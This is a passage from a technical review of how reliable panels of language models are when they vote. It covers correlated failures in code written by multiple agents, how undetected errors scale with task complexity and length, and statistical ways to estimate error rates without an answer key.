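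The error appeared in all three languages and with several agents. Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. Their counts by language are consistent with a group of 16 programs (four in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust) that all failed on the same 419 inputs, plus one separate pair. Using different agents made little difference. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on identical inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents.

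The ratio of 429 observed joint failures to 115 expected ones understates this dependence, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs and chance overlaps with its failures make up roughly three quarters of the expected count. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 5 expected if failures were independent.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits some rarer failures. For example, some programs measured an angle from the other side, which is equivalent to the reference program's method in exact arithmetic but gave different results in borderline cases because the specification required limited precision. The specification does not determine which result is right in those cases. The circumcircle error is different, because the specification defines the geometrical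 problem clearly and the programs solve it incorrectly.

### How much the vote helped

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. A majority vote lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst groups failed 419 times. If 16 programs share the circumcircle error, about a quarter of all groups contain at least two of them, and each of those groups fails on all 419 inputs. In groups of five, 20% would contain at least three of the 16, so adding two more programs would not help much.

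These figures are upper limits on U. Ron and colleagues counted a group as failed on an input if at least two members failed, whether or not their outputs matched. A system that releases an answer only when two outputs match would reject some of these cases. With an average of 131 failures per million, U is therefore at most 0.013%. For the circumcircle error, the limit is probably close to the actual rate, because each condition is either true or false.

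A single bad program accounts for much of the improvement. The program with 10,469 failures raises the average for single programs from 173 to 387, but it causes few failures in a group of three because the other two programs can outvote it. Without it, the average for groups of three would be between 112 and 140, so voting would reduce failures by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 instead of 3. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that removing the worst program from the 1986 data lowers the factor from 19 to 11.

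The protection still has some value, since an operator may not know that one member is bad. The bad program passed 200 random tests, although it had only about a 12% chance of doing so. Longer testing would have caught it easily, but the circumcircle error is harder to find because each program that has it fails on only one input in 2,400.

A unanimity rule, which requires all three outputs to match, would have worked better than a majority rule in both experiments. In the 1986 data, all three members of an average group failed together on about 1.1 inputs per million, while at least two failed on 37. In the 2026 experiment, groups made up entirely of programs with the circumcircle error would bring the average for all three failing together to about 14 per million or slightly more. The programs were so reliable that the unanimity rule would have left no more than about 0.2% of inputs unanswered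 in either experiment.

### Two hundred and twenty-four problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest problems. Each model wrote programs in five languages with three styles of prompt, and produced five samples for each combination. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2 but none of the largest frontier models. The study excluded problems that most programs solved and problems that most could not, so its failure rates do not describe ordinary programming work.

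They discarded the programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41% of them. They then tested the rest on ten ordinary inputs per problem and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. A program or a group counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. A group passes a test if more than half of its members pass it.

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain that Nogueira and colleagues calculated for programs that fail independently, and groups of five achieved 44%. The five-program result implies that independent failures would have raised reliability to about 0.95.

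The reliability figures probably describe only the ordinary inputs, because the paper's other counts imply that 68% of the screened programs passed every test. As in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a vote can fail without matching outputs, so a reliability of 0.91 means that a wrong output won the vote on at most 9% of problems.

Using different models helped more than using different languages or prompts. The table gives the share of the possible gain that groups of five achieved.

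| What the members had in common | Same for all five | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt style | 42% | 44% |

The choice of models also mattered. Groups of five drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the possible gain. Voting made the results worse for the pair of Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, as theory predicts when most members fail on the same inputs. No combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 in its best combination, with GPT-4.1-mini.

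Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. On one problem about connected areas in a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how its values were arranged. Programs can therefore fail in different patterns because of the same misunderstanding. Different patterns are still better for a panel than identical ones, because a vote can correct an error on inputs where most members happen to be right.

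### Overlap on edge cases

Nogueira and colleagues measured overlap between pairs of programs that had each failed at least one test by counting the tests that both had failed. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, chance alone would produce F₁ × F₂ / T shared failures on average. The overlap score is the observed number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation expected by chance. The score averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, and Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures are more closely aligned on difficult inputs.

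Part of this increase comes from the number of tests. Two programs that fail the same 3 of 10 tests score 3.0, while two that fail the same 6 of 20 score 4.4, although both pairs fail 30% of the tests and overlap completely. The score equals the error correlation multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. Dividing the scores by this factor gives a correlation of about 0.68 on ten ordinary inputs and 0.77 on 21 edge cases. These figures are rough because the number of edge cases varied between problems.

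Even this smaller increase is uncertain. If the three screening tests came from the ten ordinary ones, only seven ordinary tests remained, and the correlation on ordinary inputs would be about 0.83, which would mean there was no increase. The experiment shows strong overlap on both kinds of input but gives only weak evidence that the overlap is stronger on edge cases.

### Whether stronger models fail more alike

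Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had less overlap with other models. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an average overlap score of 0.80, compared with 2.40 for the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, so that pattern is not limited to multiple choice.

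The two papers measure different things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models' wrong answers match, while Nogueira and colleagues counted how often two programs failed the same test, regardless of what the programs produced. U for a panel of two depends on both rates. Stronger models could fail together less often but match more often when they do, as in this invented example:

| | Each model wrong | Both wrong | Wrong answers match | U |
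|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weaker models | 30% | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Two stronger models | 10% | 2% | 75% | 1.5% |

The stronger models have a much lower error correlation (0.11 instead of 0.52), but they agree more often when both are wrong. Both findings would be true of these models, and U would still be much lower for the stronger pair.

Each measurement also has a bias that could contribute to the difference. The overlap score can reach its maximum only when two programs fail the same number of tests. If a strong model's program fails one test out of ten and a weak model's program fails that test and four others, their score is only 1.0, even though the weak program fails wherever the strong one does. Strong models can appear less similar to weaker ones because they fail fewer tests. In the multiple-choice data, errors in the answer key can have the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues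 add that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and so attract better models.

The older experiments also do not establish whether voting helps more or less as programs become more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs from the 1986 data. The advantage of a majority of three over a single program fell from a factor of 19 to 7 when they removed four programs, but rose to 59 when they removed ten. In the NASA data, they compared six operating conditions and found that voting generally helped less where single programs were more reliable. It reduced failures by a factor of 64 in a condition where single programs failed on 0.64% of inputs, but only by a factor of 2 where they failed on 0.004%.

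### Dependent failures and useful redundancy

Ron and colleagues conclude that redundancy with coding agents is useful, while Nogueira and colleagues emphasize that correlated failures limit its benefit. The results support both conclusions. In the 2026 repetition, voting reduced average failures to about a third, but an estimate that assumed independent failures would have been 0.3 per million instead of 131, about 400 times too low. In the 1986 experiment, voting reduced failures by a factor of 19, but an estimate based on the same assumption would have been about 30 times too low.

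Knight and Leveson, who ran the original experiment, wrote that their result meant N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. They objected to relying on it for extreme reliability, such as the one failure in a billion hours that aviation regulators expect of critical systems.

Choosing one good program can also be more reliable than using several. All 11 Codex programs that passed the screen in the 2026 repetition ran on a million inputs without a failure, so any one of them did better than the average group of three. Ron and colleagues could identify these programs only because they had a reference program. An operator with enough graded tests could make the same choice, and would then need a panel mainly to catch errors too rare for those tests to reveal.

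## How the rate changes with task complexity

U does not rise steadily with difficulty across the tests described so far, which range from school arithmetic to graduate chemistry. For example, Liu's four-model panel had a higher U on the school arithmetic of GSM8K than on the competition problems of MATH-500. One reason is that "complexity" covers several properties of a task, which affect a panel in different ways.

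### What complexity can mean

Most studies use "task complexity" to mean item difficulty, which is how often those who attempt an item get it wrong. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, difficulty is the probability that a member drawn at random from the population that supplies the panel will fail on the item. Exam results and expert ratings measure difficulty for people, not for models. Models may all fail on a question that people find easy, or all answer correctly about a fact that few people remember.

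The number of dependent steps in a task is separate from the difficulty of each step. Solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes more than a million moves, but each move is easy for someone who knows the method. By contrast, a specialist medical question may take a single step that depends on knowledge few people have.

Tasks also differ in how open-ended the answer is. On GPQA, changing this was enough to change W, even though the science stayed the same. Inputs to a single program can also vary, as the edge cases did in the coding experiments. Results for one of these properties do not carry over to the others, so anyone claiming that panels fail more on "complex" tasks needs to specify which property changed.

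### Three quantities behind U

For a panel of two that must agree,

U = [p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)] × m

The part in square brackets is W, which depends on each member's error rate p and the correlation ρ between members' errors. The last factor, m, is the share of joint errors on which the wrong answers match.

Harder tasks raise p by definition, if difficulty means difficulty for these models. The other two quantities can move in either direction, as in these invented task classes:

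| Task class | p | ρ | m | Coverage | U | Accepted-answer error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 0.4 | 60% | 87.4% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Hard, nothing else changed | 40% | 0.4 | 60% | 61.0% | 15.4% | 25.2% |
| Hard, less correlated errors | 40% | 0.1 | 60% | 49.4% | 11.0% | 22.3% |
| Hard, scattered wrong answers | 40% | 0.4 | 10% | 48.2% | 2.6% | 5.3% |

In the last row, members err four times as often as on the easy tasks, but U is slightly lower. The accepted-answer error rate is still higher because the panel accepts far fewer answers.

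Correlation also matters less when members err often, because many errors then coincide by chance. Lowering ρ from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces W by 59% when p is 10%, but by only 28% when p is 40%.

### Medical questions up to expert level

On multiple-choice medical questions, undetected errors became much more common as difficulty rose. Wang and colleagues sampled Qwen3-8B, a small model, eight times per question on four question sets. The table shows the results of releasing an answer whenever all eight samples agree in the first round. U is calculated from the published coverage and error rates.

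| Question set | Coverage | Accepted-answer error rate | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% | 12.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% | 23% |

Coverage hardly changed across the first three sets, so the level of agreement showed almost nothing of the decline in reliability. On MedXpertQA, coverage fell by about half, but U still nearly doubled. The model was unanimously right on about 6% of those questions and unanimously wrong on 23%, so a unanimous answer was almost four times as likely to be wrong as right.

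Guessing cannot explain this, because eight random choices among four options would all match about once in 16,000 questions. The model must be strongly biased toward particular wrong options, so its wrong answers often matched on the hardest set.

All eight votes came from the same model, so these rates do not apply to a panel of different models. The rates also depend on the model used. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model of similar size, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. The two models' rates on MedQA differ by more than Qwen3-8B's rates on MedQA and MMLU-Pro do. The two question sets also differ in more than difficulty, since MMLU-Pro questions can have up to ten options.

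If the samples disagreed, the system searched a medical library for evidence on the disputed points and asked again, for up to eight rounds. Answers that took longer to settle were less reliable, with the error rate rising from 13.4% when all samples agreed immediately to 58.2% for answers settled in the fourth round. The later prompts included the model's earlier answers and an instruction to respond with "lower entropy" (less uncertainty), so some of this late agreement probably came from the instructions.

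Wang and colleagues also tested whether opposing evidence would change unanimous answers. The model wrote two to four search queries meant to find support for other options, and the system retrieved up to eight documents. The researchers then reran all eight samples, instructing the model to take the documents seriously but to change its answer only if the evidence warranted it. An answer "flipped" if it no longer had a majority.

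Across the three easier question sets, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. One question described a patient who developed pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke. All eight samples gave the cause as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, which is common outside hospitals. With added information about hospital-acquired infections, all eight changed to the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*.

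Control tests on MedQA showed that the content of the documents caused the flips:

| What the model received | Wrong answers that flipped | Right answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing evidence and an instruction to reconsider | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Opposing evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Unrelated documents and an instruction to reconsider | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Only the instruction to reconsider | 0% | 0% |

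The probe is a weak safeguard. If a system withheld every MedQA answer that flipped, it would catch 14 of the 100 undetected errors but also withhold about 27 right answers. U would fall from 7.9% to 6.8%. The effect also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers in one test, but it also changed up to 28.3% of its right ones.

### Hard problems with few matching errors

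Mathematics problems with open answers show a different pattern. The next table uses Liu's results for four models from different developers. It shows how often the panel's most common answer was wrong and how often all four models gave that wrong answer.

| Problem set | Most common answer wrong | All four gave it (U) | Share of the panel's errors that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
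| MATH-500 | 4.4% | 0.4% | 9% |
| OlympiadBench | 26.6% | 4.0% | 15% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |

The panel did worst on the 60 AIME competition problems, but it was not unanimously wrong on any of them. With so few problems, this could be luck. Liu's law predicts an average of only 0.8 unanimous errors on these problems and about a 44% chance of none.

Counting cases where at least three of the four models agreed gives better evidence that the wrong answers scattered. On the 26 AIME problems where the most common answer was wrong, no more than two models agreed on it. On OlympiadBench, at least three models agreed on the most common answer in about 30% of the cases where it was wrong. At that rate, the chance of finding no such agreement in the 26 AIME cases would be about one in 10,000. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so different mistakes seldom lead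 to the same number. Mistakes in OlympiadBench's answer key could explain part of the difference, and faulty keys probably also explain why half of the panel's recorded errors on GSM8K were unanimous.

The benchmarks differed mainly in how often the models erred and whether their wrong answers matched. Error correlation does not explain the pattern. Between models from different developers, it averaged 0.48 on GSM8K, 0.47 on MATH-500, 0.41 on AIME 2024 and 0.56 on AIME 2025.

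Harder problems also did not raise the rate of joint failure in Chen's pool of 67 models, where W was 4.4% on MATH-Hard and 5.2% on the generally easier MATH-500. The data show that W need not rise much with difficulty, but not that it is lower on MATH-Hard, because the 95% confidence intervals (2.3% to 7.3% and 3.0% to 8.1%) largely overlap. In a pool this large, W depends on the few problems that no model solves or that the marking program cannot mark properly, so it would not change if problems only became harder for the average model. The models' hidden scores were also less correlated on MATH-Hard (0.69, compared with 0.78 on MATH-500).

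Even if wrong answers usually differ from one another, many models can give the same wrong answer to some questions. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* examined questions on which the most common answer was wrong. That answer typically accounted for between two-thirds and three-quarters of all wrong answers. Matching errors do the most damage on these questions, so a low average matching rate offers little protection there.

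Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much such preferences explain. Using the repeated samples from the GPT-4.1 family that Ding had analyzed, they estimated how often the model chose each answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement seen when the leading answer was wrong. On AIME it reproduced only 59% to 78%, so something else, possibly differences in how each run was set up, also made samples from the same run agree. When they ran five open-weight models under one fixed procedure, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both question sets.

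### Tasks with many steps

A panel that is reliable on each step of a long task can still often get the whole task wrong. Suppose each step uses the answer the panel released at the previous step, and any wrong answer makes the final result wrong. If each step has an undetected error rate of u and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one undetected error in n steps is 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ.

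| Undetected errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the total undetected error rate at 1% over 100 steps, the rate per step has to be about 0.01%. Some real tasks can tolerate a higher rate per step, because a later step may reveal an earlier error or the error may not affect the result.

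Dependence between steps can also reduce the share of tasks that contain an error, for a given number of wrong steps. Suppose again that 0.4% of all steps are wrong. If no two errors fall in the same task, 40% of 100-step tasks contain one. If every step in an affected task is wrong, only 0.4% of tasks are affected. Dependence between panel members, by contrast, makes undetected errors more common.

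Errors tend to cluster within a task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how often language models lost track of the state of a problem as they reasoned step by step. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Only the rate after correct steps affects the chance of a fully correct run. If that rate stayed at 3.1%, a model would complete 20 steps without an error 53% of the time. However, the fitted error rate started at 2.0% and rose as the reasoning became longer, so a test on short tasks would underestimate the risk of error on long ones.

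When a wrong step passes a panel's vote, every member receives the same false input, which becomes a shared cause of later failures. A test that always supplies correct input can estimate how often a run first goes wrong, but it cannot show whether the panel would later notice the error.

Coverage compounds in the same way. If the panel agrees on 99% of steps, it gets through 100 steps without help only 37% of the time. A strict rule that keeps u low may therefore stop most long tasks at least once.

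The members could instead work separately and vote only on the final result. If each member gets 1% of steps wrong, it completes a 100-step task correctly 37% of the time, and two members with independent errors would both be right on 13% of tasks. Their wrong results may well differ, which would keep U low, but the panel would release few answers.

### Voting at every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting at each step to solve Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini proposed one move, given the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

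Suppose each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are the same. For a required lead of k votes, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / [1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ]

If a single answer is right 99.9% of the time (p) and the winning answer must lead by three votes (k), the chance that the vote picks a wrong move is about one in a billion, so the chance of any wrong move in a solution of about a million moves is about 0.1%. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. If single answers are wrong 5% of the time, a lead of four votes keeps the chance of any error below 1% over 100 steps, and a lead of seven keeps it below 1% over a million.

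The system completed the puzzle without an error, which shows that voting can work over very long tasks. But the formula assumes that every step is equally difficult. If a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on some step, collecting more votes only makes that wrong answer more likely to win. To keep the total failure rate at 1% over 100 steps, no more than about one step in 10,000 can be like this, however many votes the system collects.

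Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps and found none that was wrong both times. This is weak evidence of independence. If the model errs on 0.1% of steps and the two runs have an error correlation of 0.1, only about one step in 10,000 would be wrong both times on average, so finding none would not be surprising.

In the full run of a million steps, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps if errors had been independent and all steps equally hard. The observed number was much higher when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. It fell when the system discarded those answers, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

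Towers of Hanoi is unusually well suited to this method. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, because each call involved only one small problem. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment did not test planning. Each step had a single known answer, which made votes easy to compare. Few office tasks divide into steps like these.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes step-by-step voting for business tasks such as checking invoices and contracts. The system divides a task into small actions, has five models perform each one, groups similar answers and accepts the largest group if it contains at least 60% of them. Otherwise it adds more answers, up to thirteen. For models that are each wrong 5% of the time, the paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions, the "Six Sigma" target used in manufacturing.

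That figure is a calculation. According to an appendix, the error rates follow directly from the binomial formula, which gives the chance that most members are wrong if their errors are independent. For thirteen members, the formula actually gives about 1.0 per million. The thirteen-member calculation also does not describe the system, which can stop after five answers. Three matching answers out of five are enough to meet the 60% rule, and at least three of five independent members would be wrong on about 1,160 actions per million. Even if the system extended the vote after every 3–2 split, as it does in some of the paper's examples, at least four of the first five answers would be wrong on 30 actions per million. The wrong answers might not match, but the binomial formula counts them as failures either way.

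Correlation has a much larger effect. Patel and colleagues give a formula for it, which amounts to the common-shock model described earlier:

error rate = (1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × p

The reported error correlation between models from different developers is 0.08. With p at 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, which is over a thousand times the stated result. At that rate, 33% of 100-step tasks would contain an undetected error. The correlation is also low compared with other measurements. Liu's average of 0.47 for models from different families would give an undetected error rate of 2.4% per step, and 91% of 100-step tasks would contain at least one, although errors may be less correlated on easy actions than on benchmark questions.

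The paper nevertheless concludes that a panel can meet the Six Sigma target with a correlation ρ as high as 0.99. This appears to be an algebra mistake, because the published expression gives 1 − ρ instead of ρ. Solving for ρ with thirteen members gives a limit of about 0.00005.

A panel's error rate can be higher than the formula that Patel and colleagues call an upper bound. For example, if members fail with probability 0.6 on 1.24% of steps and with probability 0.043 on the rest, their average error rate is still 5% and their correlation 0.08, but a majority of thirteen is wrong on about 1% of steps.

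Adding members would not solve the problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates the error rate of an infinitely large majority vote, using the range of correlations measured between open-weight models from different families. If each member is right 80% of the time, the panel's error rate would still be between 21% and 90% of a single member's. The same formula and correlations imply that if each member has a 5% error rate, the lowest rate a panel could reach is between 0.04% and 3.7%. All of these error rates are above the 0.01% needed for 100 steps. The rate could be lower for a particular kind of step, as in Towers of Hanoi, but an operator would have to measure it.

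### Measuring how U depends on complexity

To measure this dependence, an operator first needs a complexity score that does not use the panel's answers. It could be the number of dependent steps, the number of documents a task requires, the failure rate of human candidates, or the error rate of models outside the panel. Outside models may share the panel's weaknesses, but their results do not contain the panel's random errors. The operator should fix the score and divide its range into groups, called strata, before running the test, because moving the boundaries afterwards can make the dependence look stronger or weaker.

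Scoring difficulty by the panel's own failures makes the result circular. Suppose the panel has a 5% chance of an undetected error on each of 1,000 equally difficult tasks. If the operator runs one test and labels the roughly 50 tasks with undetected errors "hard", the undetected error rate is 100% on hard tasks and zero on the rest. If the panel then answered all the tasks again, the rate would be about 5% in both groups.

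Disagreement within the panel is also a poor measure of difficulty for this purpose. Liu estimates the difficulty of whole problem sets from the rate at which two models disagree, and the resulting ranking is sensible, from 3% on GSM8K to 60% or more on AIME and GPQA. But if an operator sorts single tasks by disagreement, every unanimous error falls into the easiest stratum. Under a unanimity rule, U is then zero in all the other strata.

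Within each stratum, the operator grades a random sample of tasks and records coverage and U. The operator also records the members' error rates, W and the share of matching wrong answers, which helps to explain any change. Combining strata can hide large differences. When Farajiamiri and colleagues gave 34 models a shared report on each radiology question, the report increased agreement on a wrong majority answer for 1 of 65 questions in one set (2%) and 10 of 104 in the other (10%). The combined figure is 7%. Chance could produce a difference this large between the sets about one time in twenty.

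Differences between small groups of questions can also arise by chance. Among Wang and colleagues' unanimous MedQA answers, the error rate was 26.2% for emergency medicine and 10.8% for neurology. The emergency medicine rate comes from 11 errors in 42 questions. If every specialty had the same true error rate of 13.4%, at least one of eleven groups of 42 questions would have 11 or more errors about one time in five.

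Difficulty still varies within a stratum, so the operator should count undetected errors directly rather than calculate them from average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried the calculation on GPQA, assuming the model had its average accuracy on every question. For three of four sets of results, the calculation predicted that the most common of 50 answers would be wrong at most 0.6% of the time. Across all four sets, it was wrong 42% to 60% of the time. The calculation failed because the model usually chose the same wrong option on many questions, which average accuracy doesn't show.

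With several strata, the operator can fit a curve. A common choice for a rate r is logistic regression:

log[r / (1 − r)] = a + b × complexity score

Fitting coverage and the accepted-answer error rate separately and multiplying them to get U is safer than fitting a single logistic curve to U. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, but U can rise and then fall as tasks get more complex. For example, if coverage drops from 90% to 50% to 10% while the accepted-answer error rate grows from 1% to 10% to 30%, U rises from 0.9% to 5% and then falls to 3%.

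The fitted curve applies only to the range of complexity tested, and extrapolating beyond it can fail badly. For example, suppose four medical question sets are equally spaced in difficulty. A logistic curve fitted to the accepted-answer error rates for the three easier sets (MedQA, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA) predicts 28% for the fourth, MedXpertQA, but the measured rate was 79%. The equal spacing is arbitrary, but an operator who had tested only the three easier sets would have no better way to place the fourth. Tasks beyond the tested range should therefore go to a person until the operator has graded a sample of them.

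## Estimating the rate without an answer key

An operator can grade test tasks in advance, but once the panel is in use, the right answers are usually unknown. The operator then has only a record of votes, and votes alone cannot determine U. Suppose three models answer 1,000 yes/no questions and agree on 800 of them:

| | No unanimous answer is wrong | 5% of unanimous answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
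| Unanimous and right | 800 | 760 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 0 | 40 |
| Split | 200 | 200 |

The operator sees 800 unanimous answers and 200 splits in both cases, although U is zero in the first and 4% in the second. Asking more questions would not help, because the two cases would still look the same. Any method of estimating U without an answer key has to add an assumption or outside information, and the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption or information.

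### What votes leave open

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version of this. They consider models that label items yes or no, and ask what the votes reveal about θ, here the share of items whose true label is yes. Each pattern of votes occurs with a frequency of

(1 − θ) × (its frequency among "no" items) + θ × (its frequency among "yes" items)

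If each pattern is as common among items whose true label is yes as among items whose true label is no, this formula gives the same result for every θ from 0 to 1, so the votes can't determine θ or U. For example, when a panel votes unanimously yes on 60% of items and unanimously no on 20%, U is 20% if every true label is yes and 60% if every true label is no.

Only evidence from outside the votes can rule out the possibility that a good model's votes are unrelated to the truth, though nobody expects them to be. Assuming that models say yes at least as often to "yes" items as to "no" items does not rule it out, because equal frequencies satisfy that assumption. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also prove that any method that calculates valid 95% confidence intervals for θ from votes alone must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time, however many items it uses.

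Graded examples narrow the range. Suppose a panel of judges unanimously approves 70% of candidate answers, and graded examples show that it approves at least 90% of right answers and at most 20% of wrong ones. If θ is the share of candidates that are right, the approval rate is at least 0.9 × θ and at most θ + 0.2 × (1 − θ), so θ lies between 62.5% and 77.8%. At most 37.5% of the candidates are wrong, and the panel approves at most 20% of those, so U is at most 7.5%. This bound holds no matter how strongly the judges' errors depend on one another, as long as the graded examples are representative of the tasks in use.

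Recording which model cast each vote also helps. In a test with three models that labeled text as toxic or not, using each model's votes and measured accuracy gave a range for θ about half as wide as using only the number of votes.

### Inferring accuracy from disagreement

Latent-class models treat the right answer as a hidden variable and estimate each member's accuracy from how often the members disagree. The approach goes back at least to Dawid and Skene in 1979. The basic form assumes that the members' errors are independent given the right answer.

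Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, use a simple version for yes/no votes. Let a be twice a member's accuracy minus 1, so that a coin toss scores 0 and a perfect member scores 1. For each pair of members, let c be twice their agreement rate minus 1. If their errors are independent, c for the pair is the product of their two values of a. Three members give three such equations, which can be solved for each member:

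a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

For example, if three independent members are each 90% accurate, each pair agrees on 82% of tasks. Each c is then 0.64, each a is 0.8, and the formula correctly returns 90%.

Now suppose members 1 and 2 are wrong together on 5% of tasks instead of 1%, while member 3 still errs independently. Members 1 and 2 then agree on 90% of tasks, which raises c for that pair to 0.80.

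| | Accuracy of members 1 and 2 | Accuracy of member 3 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 90% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Estimate | 94.7% | 85.8% | 0.04% |

The estimated accuracy is too high for the two members that share errors and too low for the independent one. The estimate of W, which equals U under a unanimity rule on yes/no tasks, is too low by a factor of about 13. In the extreme case, three copies of one model that always give the same answers would each get an estimated accuracy of 100%.

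Medical statisticians use the same models to evaluate diagnostic tests when no test is perfect. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023), Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 500 patients and five tests. Four were antibody tests that tended to miss the same infected patients. The fifth, a bacterial culture, erred independently and wrongly flagged only 1% of uninfected people. When the statistical model assumed that all five tests erred independently, its 95% interval for the culture's false-positive rate contained the true value in only 8.3% of datasets, compared with 96.9% for a model that allowed for shared errors among infected patients. When the culture detected an infection that all four antibody tests had missed, the independence model tended to count the result as a false positive. Assuming independence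 could likewise lead to underrating an AI panel's most useful member, if that member is often right when several similar models are wrong.

In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated tests for leishmaniasis and tuberculosis. They found that the bias from assuming that tests err independently hardly changed when the sample grew from 2,000 to 5,000 patients. They also cite evidence that common checks of a model's fit do not reliably show which tests share errors. Poor fit does not always mean bias either, since in simulations based on HIV tests the independence model fitted badly but its estimates were unbiased. When Okkaoglu and colleagues searched for dependence between tests among both infected and uninfected patients, only 43% to 59% of the model fits converged at the largest sample size.

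For larger panels, Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose a correction that calculates each member's accuracy with every possible pair of partners and takes the median. In a real classification task, the uncorrected method scored 64.8 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. The correction raised the score to 68.1, and the same number of labeled examples gave 71.8. The median works if most groups of three contain no pair that shares errors. A panel of three has only one group of three, and nearly every pair of language models shares errors to some degree.

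Platanios and colleagues instead formulated the task as an optimization problem based on agreement rates, as *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) recounts. But *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that the correlation between two members is a separate unknown, which their error rates do not determine. On yes/no tasks, two members agree with probability

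1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2 × (probability that both are wrong)

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. An agreement rate of 90% could mean that each is wrong on 5% of tasks and never at the same time, or that each is wrong on 25% and both are wrong on 20%. An optimizer can choose between these only by preferring one amount of dependence to another, and that preference is itself an assumption.

### Counting errors that two reviewers find

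Capture–recapture comes from ecology, where researchers mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For a panel, two reviewers separately look for errors in the same set of released answers. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all errors, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. Together the reviewers found 46, so by this estimate they missed 4.

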